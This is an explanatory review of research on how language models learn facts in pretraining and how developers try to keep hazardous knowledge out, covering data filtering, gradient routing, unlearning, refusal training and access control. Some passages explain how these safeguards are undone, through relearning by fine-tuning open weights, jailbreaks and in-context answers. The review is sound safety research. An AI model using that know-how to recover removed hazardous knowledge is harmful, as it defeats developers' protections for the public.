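# What Fact-Learning Research Implies for Controlling What Language Models Know

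## How does a language model come to know a fact, and where can developers intervene?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models on huge numbers of web pages, books and scientific papers, and the models learn facts from that text without anyone deciding which ones. Most of these facts are harmless, but a few, such as laboratory methods that make a virus spread more easily, could help someone do great damage. Developers can try to keep this target knowledge out of a model, remove it later, or control who can ask for it. How well each approach works depends a good deal on how the model learned the fact.

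### How training puts a fact into a model

Training begins with pretraining. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. It computes those probabilities from its parameters, which are numbers that start out random; a mid-sized research model has about seven billion. The training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows and calculates which small change to each parameter would have made that token more probable. These directions of change form the gradient. A gradient update averages them over a batch of many passages and moves the parameters one small step in the resulting direction. Pretraining consists of a very large number of these updates. The procedure doesn't mark any sentence as a fact. A model learns the capital of France, just as it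 learns to put "of" after "capital", because doing so makes the next token easier to predict.

Fine-tuning applies the same training procedure later, to a smaller set of text chosen for a purpose. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, but anyone who has the model's parameters can also fine-tune it.

Since the model deals in probabilities, its knowledge of a fact comes in degrees. Researchers often measure it by the log probability of the answer. They give the model the beginning of a statement and add up the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to each token of the correct ending:

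log p(answer | prompt) = log p(token 1 | prompt) + log p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a natural log probability of about −6.9, and each increase of 0.7 roughly doubles the probability. Log probability shows learning that a right-or-wrong test misses, because the correct answer can become much more likely long before the model would produce it.

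Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, used this measure to track how models learn facts. They had GPT-4 write passages about invented things, so that a model could not have learned the facts from earlier text. One passage describes political reform on Mars under a leader named Zorgon. The researchers then resumed pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, an open research model with one or seven billion parameters, and mixed the passages into the ordinary data. After each exposure (an update that includes text stating the fact), the log probability of the correct endings jumped, then fell as training continued on other text. On this account, a model learns a fact when new exposures arrive before it has lost the gains from earlier ones.

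### Reciting a fact, answering about it and using it

A model that "knows" about Zorgon may be able to finish the sentence from the passage word for word. It may be able to finish a reworded version, or answer a question about who led Mars through its reforms. Or it may be able to combine the sentence with others in the passage and conclude that the Zorgon government sped up Mars's move to democracy.

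Chang and colleagues wrote 1,800 test items, with separate items for each of these. An exposure to the passage raised the log probability most for the exact sentence, less for the paraphrase and least for the combination. When they reworded the passage at every exposure instead of repeating it, the gap between the exact sentence and the paraphrase almost disappeared. This suggests that a model learns to recite a hazardous document copied across many websites more than to understand it, and that several independent descriptions of the same method would be more worrying.

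Even the hardest of these items only requires the model to fill in a blank, and using facts in a task requires more. To draft a plausible constitution for Zorgon's successor, a model would need to know many facts about Mars and have some skill in choosing among them. To help someone whose biology experiment has failed, it would need similar knowledge and skill in biology. Developers care most about using facts in tasks, but experiments on fact learning mostly measure easier kinds of knowing.

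### Five places to intervene

Developers can first intervene before training starts, by removing text about the target knowledge from the training data. This is called data filtering, and it works to the extent that a fact gains probability only from text that states or implies it. If every passage about Zorgon is removed, no update pushes the model towards his name. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic did this for information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained a small language model as a classifier to score each document for harmfulness, dropped the documents above a threshold, and pretrained a new model from scratch on the rest. Setting the threshold is a judgement call, because the same page on viral genetics may help both a vaccine researcher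 and an attacker.

Filtering whole documents is also coarse, because a model learns token by token. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from scraps of French inside English pages. They therefore filter individual tokens. But no training-data filter can control what a model reads while it is in use. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered biology text out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, and found that these models still did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

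During training, a developer can steer where the model stores a fact, because the training program can choose which parameters each update changes. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced gradient masking so that chosen text updates only a chosen region of the network. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) refined the technique by reserving a small share of the components in each layer for the target knowledge. When a passage carries the label "Zorgon", the program cancels the update everywhere outside the reserved region. When a passage carries the label "safe", the program switches the reserved region off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text with an uncertain label updates the whole network as usual. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which should remove the model's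 knowledge of Zorgon.

The advantage over filtering is that this method tolerates labelling mistakes. In a model of 64 million parameters, Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled target text still updated mainly the reserved region, apparently because that region already handled such text. Their largest model had 254 million parameters, so it is an open question whether the separation would be as clean in a frontier system. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to separate add-on modules for different categories of data, which an operator can switch on and off individually. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) start from a finished mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. They add new sub-networks, train the model further to concentrate the hazardous knowledge there,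 and remove those sub-networks before release.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. What updates have written, other updates can overwrite; the trouble is that the same parameters also serve other purposes. CUT, a method that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published together with a set of test questions, has to strike the usual compromise. It minimises

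L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The forget term takes hazardous text and pushes the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text) towards those produced by a novice prompt. CUT finds the direction by comparing the activations for prompts of the form "You are a novice at…" and "You are an expert at…". The retain term penalises any change in the activations on ordinary text, and α sets the balance between the two terms. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on a broad exam of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But CUT also removed a good deal of legitimate knowledge, as accuracy on the ordinary virology questions within that exam fell from 52.4% to 22.9%.

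A low score also does not show whether the knowledge is gone or only blocked. Li and colleagues mostly failed to read the answers from the unlearned model's activations with a simple classifier, and they took this as a sign of a substantial change. But further training on cybersecurity text restored the performance of a related model. This return of removed knowledge through new training is called relearning.

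Refusal training changes what a model outputs but leaves the fact stored in its parameters. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples in which an assistant turns down dangerous requests, so that a polite refusal becomes the most probable reply to questions about Zorgon. The model still stores his name, and a user can get it with a jailbreak, a phrasing that the training did not cover. Abstention can look the same to the user, but a model that abstains declines because it does not have the answer. To do this, it needs some internal signal that separates the facts it has learned from those it has not. In Rathi and Radford's tests with medical questions, token-filtered models generalised better from refusal training than an unfiltered one did, even though a model trained on little text about a subject might be expected to have trouble recognising which questions to turn down.

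Developers can restrict access to knowledge without changing the model. Learned knowledge is stored in the parameters, so whoever keeps the parameter file controls access to that knowledge. A company can screen questions and answers with classifiers, and it can give different customers different models. Li and colleagues propose giving the public an unlearned model and giving approved users, such as virologists and security testers, the original, which requires the company to verify who its customers are. The scheme of Jin and colleagues suits this arrangement because the full and public models differ only in whether the hazardous sub-networks are attached. O'Brien and colleagues suggest instead that everyone use the filtered model, which for trusted users can also consult a database of what the filter removed.

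### Open and closed weights

Access restrictions require a closed-weight model, which people can use only through the developer's service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, commonly called weights. Anyone can then download them, run the model on their own machines without the developer's classifiers, and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

This is why relearning matters much more for open weights. Someone who wants Zorgon's name from a closed service has to get it through prompts. Some services let customers fine-tune a model, but Li and colleagues point out that the company can apply unlearning again before it serves the result. The owner of a downloaded copy faces no such check. If fifty updates on related text bring the name back, the removal delays that owner by about fifty updates. The name could also come back without anyone trying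 to recover it. Jin and colleagues stress that people routinely fine-tune open models after release, and they cite earlier work in which training on unrelated text was enough to revive unlearned knowledge.

So for an open model, the useful measure of a removal is how hard it is to undo. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that computing power is much of a barrier, since a person equipped to run a hundred updates can run several thousand more at little extra expense. They put more hope in the scarcity of good training text. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material should demand rarer expertise. They more or less admit that this is a guess, because it is poorly understood how the effort that goes into such a collection relates to the damage it does in fine-tuning. Resistance to retraining also has some value for closed models, as evidence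 that the knowledge is absent and not just suppressed.

### Why researchers work with stand-ins

Almost none of this research uses real weapons knowledge, because a public test of dangerous facts would spread them, and the models most researchers can afford to train are too weak to do anything dangerous. Researchers instead use proxy knowledge, which is harmless or less harmful material that stands in for hazardous knowledge.

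The most common proxy is the WMDP set (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) of Li and colleagues. It has 4,157 four-option questions (1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry), though the count differs between versions. Specialists wrote questions on topics that lead up to hazardous knowledge, are closely related to it or form part of it, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. They removed anything that seemed sensitive, including 122 biology questions. Two models scored about as well on these withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the proxy tracks more dangerous facts, but weaker evidence about anything beyond facts, since the withheld questions came from the same writers in the same format.

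Rathi and Radford target medicine and try to preserve the rest of biology because their models, at up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show a dangerous ability. Medicine is a large field that much has been written about, whereas the details that matter for a weapon are presumably rare, so a result for one may not carry over to the other. Invented facts like Zorgon's reforms give the best control because the researcher knows exactly how often they appeared in training, but the rest of the training data contains no related facts from which a model could work them out. Chang and colleagues caution that how often a model must see a real fact probably depends on how many related facts surround it.

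A model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly without knowing the facts they test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with an expected 25% for guessing. They therefore created two stricter subsets. The first keeps the 868 questions that three other models could not solve from the answer options alone. For the second, which has 1,076 questions, they measure the probability the model gives each answer separately, without showing it the alternatives.

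The deeper limitation is that knowing a list of facts is not the same as being able to use them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a low score on their test, WMDP, probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to put its facts together in the right order. A real biological attack would also require materials, equipment and laboratory skills that people mostly acquire by practice, and critics of such tests argue that these are the true bottleneck. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease that bottleneck, and that some knowledge, such as knowledge of gaps in the screening of DNA orders, helps a person get around it.

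## How many times must a model see a fact to learn it?

A filter that removes most documents about a hazardous method will probably still miss a few, which the model then trains on. Whether the model learns the method depends on how much it gains from each exposure and how much of that gain it loses before the next one. Chang and colleagues measured both with their passages about Zorgon and other invented subjects. Their account predicts that a model will never learn a fact that appears too rarely, however long training lasts.

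### What one exposure adds

The researchers split the 120 invented passages into three groups of forty. The models were trained on one group ten times in the same words, another ten times in a new paraphrase each time, and the third only once. Repeated exposures came 100 updates apart, and each update covered about 4.2 million tokens, nearly all of it ordinary text. After the last exposure, the researchers continued normal pretraining for about 1,500 updates and tracked how the gains faded. They did this with three saved versions of OLMo-7B, which had already been trained on roughly 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and with versions of OLMo-1B from similar stages.

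The log probability of the right answer doesn't peak immediately after an exposure. OLMo's training program uses momentum, which spreads the effect of each gradient over the updates that follow. Chang and colleagues therefore look for the highest value within 50 updates, and they call the rise up to that peak effectivity:

effectivity = log p(answer) at the peak − log p(answer) just before the exposure

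The first exposure to a passage had the largest effect, and each later one added a smaller, fairly steady amount. OLMo-7B gained more per exposure than OLMo-1B.

A model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each exposure to a fact than one trained on 170 billion. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, falls during pretraining and could have hidden an improvement, but the researchers still found none when they repeated the test with a constant learning rate. They suggest that longer pretraining produces better-informed models because more facts appear often enough to be learned, rather than because the models learn faster.

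### How the gain fades

To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues ask what share of the total gain is left some number of updates after the final peak. They call this share retainability:

retainability after t updates = [log p(t updates after the last peak) − log p(before the first exposure)] / [log p(at the last peak) − log p(before the first exposure)]

Retainability is 1 at the peak and 0 when the model has lost everything it gained. In nearly every condition it fell along a roughly straight line when the researchers plotted it against the logarithm of the number of updates. Between t1 and t2 updates after the peak, the retained share falls by

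a × log(t2 / t1)

where a is the decay constant. The paper's numbers fit together if the logarithm is to base ten, so a is the share of the gain that the model loses each time the number of updates grows tenfold. (Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although the formula describes logarithmic decay.)

For the 500-billion-token version of OLMo-7B, the decay constant a was 0.25 for exact sentences from a passage repeated word for word. By the formula, the model lost a quarter of its gain between the 10th and the 100th update and another quarter between the 100th and the 1,000th, so forgetting was fast at first and then slowed greatly. The gain on answers that required combining several sentences faded more slowly, with a decay constant of 0.20 after repeated passages and 0.15 after paraphrased ones.

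### Repetition and rewording

Repeating passages word for word produced a larger immediate rise than paraphrasing them, even on reworded test sentences. This is odd, because developers usually find that removing duplicate documents from the training data improves a model. Chang and colleagues think the explanation is that models forget repeated passages faster. In the same version of OLMo-7B, the decay constant for exact sentences was 0.25 after repetition and 0.21 after paraphrasing, and about a thousand updates after the last exposure both groups of passages were at a similar level. The difference in decay is modest, though. For reworded sentences the two constants were 0.25 and 0.23, and in the 1.5-trillion-token version both were 0.21.

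*Octen-WebGR* (2026) reports starker evidence from a different task, in which language models answer a search query by producing the address of the right web page. It trained models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on pairs of queries and addresses, using a set of 32 million addresses. After two exposures to each pair, the largest model ranked the correct address first for 64.3% of the queries it had trained on. The smallest model needed 16 exposures to reach 67.4%, so extra exposures made up for a more than twentyfold difference in size.

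But they had done so only for the exact queries in the training set. On 4,000 new queries for pages in the same set, the small model's success rate fell from 17.9% after two exposures to 14.5% after 16, hardly above the 13.7% it scored before training on any of these pairs. The large model reached 22.1% after two exposures. Training on several different queries for the same page did help with new queries. Web addresses are not much like facts about Mars or viruses, but the result suggests that an exposure count means little unless we also know how many different wordings it includes.

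### The learnability threshold

If retainability keeps falling along the same straight line, it eventually reaches zero. When exposures to a fact are further apart than the time this takes, the model loses each gain completely before the next exposure. Chang and colleagues call the time to reach zero the learnability threshold. They suggest that it explains why language models are poor at obscure facts, and why larger and more varied training data helps, because more facts then recur often enough for the gains to accumulate.

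A fact that appears k times in T updates has an average interval of T/k. OLMo-7B trains on 1.5 trillion tokens at 4.2 million per update, so T is about 358,000, and a fact with ten exposures appears every 35,800 updates on average. The paper's appendix lists thresholds as logarithms of token counts. For reworded test sentences after paraphrased passages, the value for the 500-billion-token version is 10.94. Read as a base-ten logarithm, that is about 87 billion tokens, or 20,800 updates. (A natural logarithm would give about 56,000 tokens, which is less than one update.) On this estimate, ten exposures are too few because the interval between them exceeds the threshold, and a fact would need about 17.

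Breaking even is not enough for a model to learn a fact quickly. With 50 exposures, the interval shrinks to 7,150 updates, well below the threshold of 20,800. But the decay constant here is 0.23, and 0.23 × log(20,800 / 7,150) is about 0.11. The model would keep about a tenth of its gain until the next exposure, so it would learn the fact very slowly, if at all.

The same arithmetic gives very different results with other values from the appendix. All rows below are for models at the 500-billion-token stage trained on paraphrased passages.

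| Model and test | Threshold in tokens | Threshold in updates | Break-even exposures in 1.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, reworded sentences | 87 billion | 20,800 | 17 |
| OLMo-7B, combining several sentences | 759 billion | 181,000 | 2 |
| OLMo-1B, reworded sentences | 22 billion | 5,200 | 69 |
| OLMo-7B, reworded sentences, small batch | 2.5 billion | 9,400 | 611 |

Combined facts have a break-even point of two because the model forgets them slowly, not because they are the easiest to learn. The model gains little each time it sees one.

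The last row comes from an experiment that cut the batch size to a sixteenth. Each exposure then raised the log probability more, presumably because the passage made up a larger share of the update, but the model also forgot faster. Chang and colleagues report that the threshold shrank by "dozens of times", which is true in tokens, but it fell by only about half in updates. Most of the drop in tokens arises because the same amount of text now takes sixteen times as many updates, and the model can forget a little at each one.

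There are good reasons not to rely on any of these thresholds. The researchers tracked forgetting for about 1,500 updates, after which their formula implies that roughly a quarter of the gain on reworded sentences remained. To estimate when the gain would disappear entirely, they extended the line more than tenfold, and more than a hundredfold for combined facts. They warn that the true threshold may differ from their estimate, which comes from passages they inserted at regular intervals. Facts in real training data appear at irregular intervals, and some conflict with text from a different date, as when a country changes its president. The researchers also measured only probabilities, not when a model would begin to produce the answer in its own text.

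### Counting exposures to real facts

Exposures to real facts are harder to count than exposures to invented ones, because a document may refer to a football team as "Buffalo", "the Bills" or just "the team". To count them, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, marked mentions of people, places and things throughout English Wikipedia, including pronouns. They then trained models of up to one billion parameters on the marked text and tested the largest every 20,000 updates. They counted a fact as learned if the model's answer changed from wrong to right between two tests, and as forgotten if it changed from right to wrong.

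Overall, the model did better on frequent facts, as expected from the accumulation account. But it also learned 8% of the facts whose subject and answer had appeared together in only one to ten passages, and forgot 5.2% of the facts whose subject and answer had appeared together in more than a thousand. Timing also seemed to matter, in ways that varied with the kind of fact. The model learned most about countries between updates 80,000 and 100,000, and most about religions between 60,000 and 80,000. Wording mattered too, since among the most frequent facts, those the model got right had a larger share of exposures in which the text explicitly named both the subject and the answer.

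These exceptions are weaker evidence against Chang and colleagues' account than they seem. When a rare fact appears shortly before a quiz, the model's recall of it is still near its peak, so the model may answer correctly and forget the fact later. Forgetting may also have been faster in the Wikipedia training, because each update covered only about 33,000 tokens, less than a hundredth of OLMo's batch, and small batches sped up forgetting in the earlier experiment. Some of the changes may be noise, since a model can easily switch between two answers that are about equally probable. But the exceptions do rule out the idea that a model knows every fact that appears more than a certain number of times and none that appear less often.

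The effect of model size is also less clear in this data. Gottesman and colleagues found that, between 170 million and one billion parameters, larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but hardly any better on rarer facts, the kind a filter would miss. Limited storage capacity may be part of the reason.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, looked directly for a cut-off. For 1,197 facts in twelve languages, they counted how many documents in the training data of a version of OLMo-7B mention both the subject and the answer. They then searched for the count that best separates the facts the model recalls from those it does not. This count was 108 documents in English, 12 in Spanish and 3,485 in Arabic.

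The cut-off of 108 is weak evidence of how many documents a model needs. It classifies 82% of the English facts correctly, but the model recalls about 80% of them, so predicting that it recalls every fact would be almost as accurate. In Arabic, practically all of the errors are facts that the model recalls although they fall below the cut-off. It is also hard to separate the languages, because a page that mentions "France" and "Paris" counts for both English and French, and a model that has learned a fact in English can sometimes answer in a language where the fact is rare. The evidence for the broader trend is much stronger than for the cut-offs, with a correlation of 0.93 across all the languages between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance that the model recalls it.

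A correlation can't show that the documents caused the learning. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested for causation by changing the training data. They took early checkpoints of OLMo 2, the successor to OLMo, and identified facts that the model was about to learn for good, such as "Picasa is a product of Google." They then replaced every document in the next stretch of data that mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer, and trained the model on the altered data.

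Accuracy on these facts fell, but it stayed between 30.7 and 66.5 percentage points above the score for always guessing the most common answer. When the researchers instead replaced every document that mentions either the subject or the answer, the model did not learn the facts at all. This meant replacing between 17.3% and 43.7% of the documents, but accuracy on other facts barely changed.

Some learning survived the milder change, perhaps because the model had kept gains from earlier exposures. The altered stretch was only 150 to 500 updates long, and Chang and colleagues' account implies that a good part of those gains should last that long. Nadkarni and colleagues also suggest that the model may have connected the subject and the answer through other documents, or drawn on text about similar names. If so, documents that never state the fact help the model learn it, and counting only explicit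 statements misses them.

The experiment also showed that chance affects whether the same exposures are enough for a model to learn a fact. When the researchers repeated a stretch of training with the same starting model and the same data in the same order, they got different results, which they attributed to unavoidable noise when training is split across many processors. In one test, they chose multiple-choice questions that OLMo 2 7B had originally learned by a certain checkpoint. Models from exact repeats of the training answered only 78% to 85% of those questions correctly.

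### Exposures before a model can recall anything

Chang and colleagues began with models already trained on at least 168 billion tokens. Near the start of training, each exposure to a fact may have much less effect. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models, usually with 44 million parameters, from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The researchers tested the models on wordings that had not appeared in training for that person, so reciting a training sentence would not help.

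The models first learned which answers were common overall, such as which cities appeared most often as birthplaces. They then stopped improving for a long stretch, doing no better than a perfect guesser who knows how common each answer is but knows nothing about the individual people. They started to connect names with attributes only after this plateau, and their knowledge then grew steadily.

During the plateau, the model develops the ability to recall facts. Attention, the part of the network that carries information from one position in the text to another, has to pick out the person's name when the model predicts the attribute. Until it does, training spreads corrections over irrelevant words, and little of their effect reaches the parameters that could store the fact. To test this explanation, the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the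 plateau, and the new model learned without a plateau. They infer that a model doesn't retain what it is trained on before the plateau ends.

The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. Since each person appeared equally often, each had appeared roughly the same number of times when recall began. None of the other experiments comes closer to a fixed exposure count, and even this count depends on the rest of the data. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues argue that a model can develop recall on the people it sees most often and then use it for everyone else. A hazardous fact would have the same advantage, since harmless text may have taught the model how to store and recall facts of that form before the hazardous one appears.

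Ordinary pretraining shows hints of a similar delay. Liu and colleagues found only a weak link between a fact's frequency and its recall after 41 billion tokens, but a strong one by 125 billion. Chang and colleagues could fit hardly any decay constants to the earliest version of OLMo-1B in their experiment because it learned so erratically.

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found that models can keep getting faster at memorising as they train. They trained small models on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits each, some of which appeared far more often than others. They counted a string as memorised when a model predicted 90% of its bits correctly. The models memorised common strings first, after many exposures each, and rare strings later, after fewer exposures. They then learned an entirely new set of strings faster than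 they had learned the original set. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new strings after a single exposure.

This seems to contradict Chang and colleagues, who saw no improvement over more than a trillion tokens. Both results could be right. Random strings all have the same format and no meaning, so a model can become very good at storing that kind of string in particular. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the speed-up stopped at a point that depended on model size, and OLMo may have reached its limit before 170 billion tokens. Neither paper tests this explanation. In any case, reproducing a string of digits is much easier than answering a question about a fact in new words.

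### Why no single number exists

A model needs more exposures to learn a fact when it starts out giving the right answer a lower probability. Suppose it answers correctly once that probability reaches one half. If the probability starts at one in twenty, because related text has already made the answer a good guess, its natural log has to rise by 2.3. If it starts at one in ten thousand, the log has to rise by 8.5, which takes nearly four times as many exposures, assuming each one adds the same amount and the model forgets nothing. A person's nationality is often easier to guess from their name than an exact date is, so the two facts need different numbers of exposures even in the same model and training run.

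The model forgets facts at a rate that depends on the batch size and the wording, and how long it forgets them depends on where the exposures fall. The number of exposures needed therefore depends on more than the fact itself. Two exposures were enough for a 14-billion-parameter model to recall most of its web addresses, but a one-billion-parameter model forgot some facts in Wikipedia even with a thousand exposures.

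Frontier models probably need fewer exposures than these experiments suggest. OLMo-7B gained more from each exposure than OLMo-1B and had longer estimated thresholds at the same stage, and developers usually train large models with large batches, which slow forgetting. But this extrapolates from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the Wikipedia results show that size does not always help with rare facts. A developer who wants a number would have to measure it in their own training run, for example by inserting invented passages as Chang and colleagues did. Even then, the number would hold only for facts as isolated as Zorgon's reforms, whereas a model will usually have read a good deal about the biology surrounding a hazardous method.

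## Does limited storage capacity keep rare facts out?

Limited storage capacity is a poor safeguard against a model learning obscure laboratory methods. A model has a fixed number of parameters, so it can't store everything in its training data, but we can't rely on training it on much of the web to fill it with common knowledge and leave no room for rare facts. Small models can, however, fail to learn rare facts for a related reason.

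*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) derives the basic limit by counting. If a computer stores each of W parameters in b bits, the model has at most 2^(bW) possible settings. If each of K facts has V possible answers, there are V^K possible lists of facts. A model that can learn any of these lists needs a different setting for each, so

b × W ≥ K × log2(V)

The right-hand side is the information content of the list. For example, a birthplace drawn at random from 200 cities contains log2(200) ≈ 7.6 bits. A model with 8-bit parameters can therefore hold at most 8 bits of facts per parameter, but only experiments can show how close training gets to that limit.

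### Counting the bits a model has stored

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented between 10,000 and 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and pronoun. These details contain about 47.6 bits of information per person. They trained models from scratch only on biographies of these people, then checked what probability each model gave to the correct details.

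A model that gives the right city a probability of 1 in 200 has learned nothing about that person's birthplace. At a probability of 50%, it has stored 6.6 of the 7.6 bits, and at 100%, it has stored all of them. Allen-Zhu and Li added up these amounts for every detail about every person, included a smaller amount for the names, and divided the total by the number of parameters. They didn't count phrases like "was born in", because these contain no information about anyone in particular.

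After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models with between one million and 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter at their best, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. The shape of the network made little difference. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits lost almost none of the stored knowledge, so these models stored about a quarter of the theoretical limit.

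Stored bits are only useful if the model can retrieve them. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned their models on questions about half the people, and the models could then answer questions on most of the facts they had memorised about the other half. But this depended on each person's biography appearing in varied wording. When every biography had one fixed text, models stored nearly as many bits but, according to the pair's earlier work, could answer almost no questions about the facts they had stored.

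### Why estimates of capacity differ

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models of up to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each token contains 11 bits, so a sequence contains 704. To find how much of a sequence a model had stored, they calculated how many bits it would take to encode the sequence using the model's predictions, and subtracted that from 704. They repeated this with increasingly large sets of sequences and took the highest total stored as the model's capacity.

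Morris and colleagues' measure counts everything in the training text, because all of it is random. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the names and details, although their models also have to learn the sentences around them. Morris and colleagues also trained for much longer. Each run covered about two billion sequences, so a model trained on a set of a million sequences saw each one about 2,000 times. Their figure is a better guide to how much a network can hold, while the 2-bit figure is a better guide to how many facts it can learn from prose.

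The number also varies with the model and the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same approach with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained tiny models on up to 49,920 random facts, with as many as 40,000 exposures to each, and tuned the training settings more thoroughly than usual. They argue that earlier work underestimated capacity. A model needed just 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table, which holds a row of parameters for every token, to learn their largest set.

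But each person or thing in this experiment had its own token, so the table grew with the data and ended up with 99% of the parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted all the model's parameters, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for every set of at least 1,560 facts, which is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result. It is unclear whether the savings elsewhere in the network would also occur in a model with a fixed vocabulary.

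### A budget for hazardous facts

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits. Suppose the target knowledge consists of 100,000 facts of 50 bits each, slightly more information per fact than in the whole biography of one of the invented people. The total is 5 million bits, or about 0.04% of the model's capacity. At 1 bit per parameter, the share is still only 0.07%.

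Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 14 billion bits is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. Their estimate relies on a rough guess about the books and an extrapolation from models less than a tenth the size. The capacity available for rare facts may also be much smaller than 14 billion bits. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the memory available for random facts is orders of magnitude below the raw parameter count, because structured knowledge uses most of the capacity. If only a thousandth of the 14 billion bits were available, the 100,000 facts would take up more than a third of it. But 1,000 facts would need only 0.4%, and the details that an attacker could not find elsewhere may well number in the thousands or fewer.

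Models probably don't have room for all the facts in the world. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise the database Wikidata in 100 passes. (Basareh and colleagues object that longer training would have produced a lower number.) However, a full model can still learn new facts. Training updates the model whether or not it has free space, and an update that makes a hazardous fact more probable can overwrite something else. Whether the model learns the fact therefore depends on how well the fact competes with the rest of the training data.

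### How low-value text slows learning

Allen-Zhu and Li tested one form of competition by diluting their biographies. One eighth of the training tokens described the people they wanted the model to learn about. The rest described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared in the training data, so the model could learn almost nothing about them.

With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored about a twentieth of what it had stored without the extra text. More exposures made up for much of the loss, raising the amount to a third of that baseline after 300 exposures and about three quarters after 1,000. This was still well short of the 2 bits per parameter that the model stores after 1,000 exposures without the extra text.

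When the researchers instead filled the other seven eighths with biographies of the same 1,000 people, the loss disappeared. The useful facts were just as far apart in both experiments, so the learnability threshold, which attributes forgetting to the interval between exposures, can't explain the difference by itself. A plausible reason is that a model soon learns repetitive text and then hardly changes in response to it, while each biography of a new person causes another update that disturbs stored facts. A hazardous document may therefore be easier to learn in a stream of near-duplicate web pages than among varied documents.

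A label can also protect useful facts from dilution. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, the loss at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of twenty to a factor of two. They compare this token to a web address such as wikipedia.org, which a model could learn to associate with text worth storing. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that adding web addresses to ordinary training text made pretraining more efficient, and that site names worked much better than endings like ".org". The paper does not establish why. If Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is right, adding web addresses could also help a model learn rare hazardous facts from a reputable scientific site.

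### When a model has room but learns nothing

Diluting the training data with real web text can stop learning almost completely, whereas diluting it with random strangers mostly delayed learning. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed similar invented biographies into educational web pages and varied the biographies' share of the tokens. The table gives the accuracy of 70-million-parameter models trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies in the mix. Guessing scores 0.4%.

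| Share of biographies in the training data | Accuracy on the biographies |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

The models had enough capacity for the biographies, which contain roughly 15 million bits, about a tenth of what 70 million parameters could hold at 2 bits each. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, accuracy stayed near zero even after the researchers extended training to 512 billion tokens, so that the model saw each biography about 3,000 times. For models with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, accuracy rose from near zero at a 30% share to about 80% at a 40% share.

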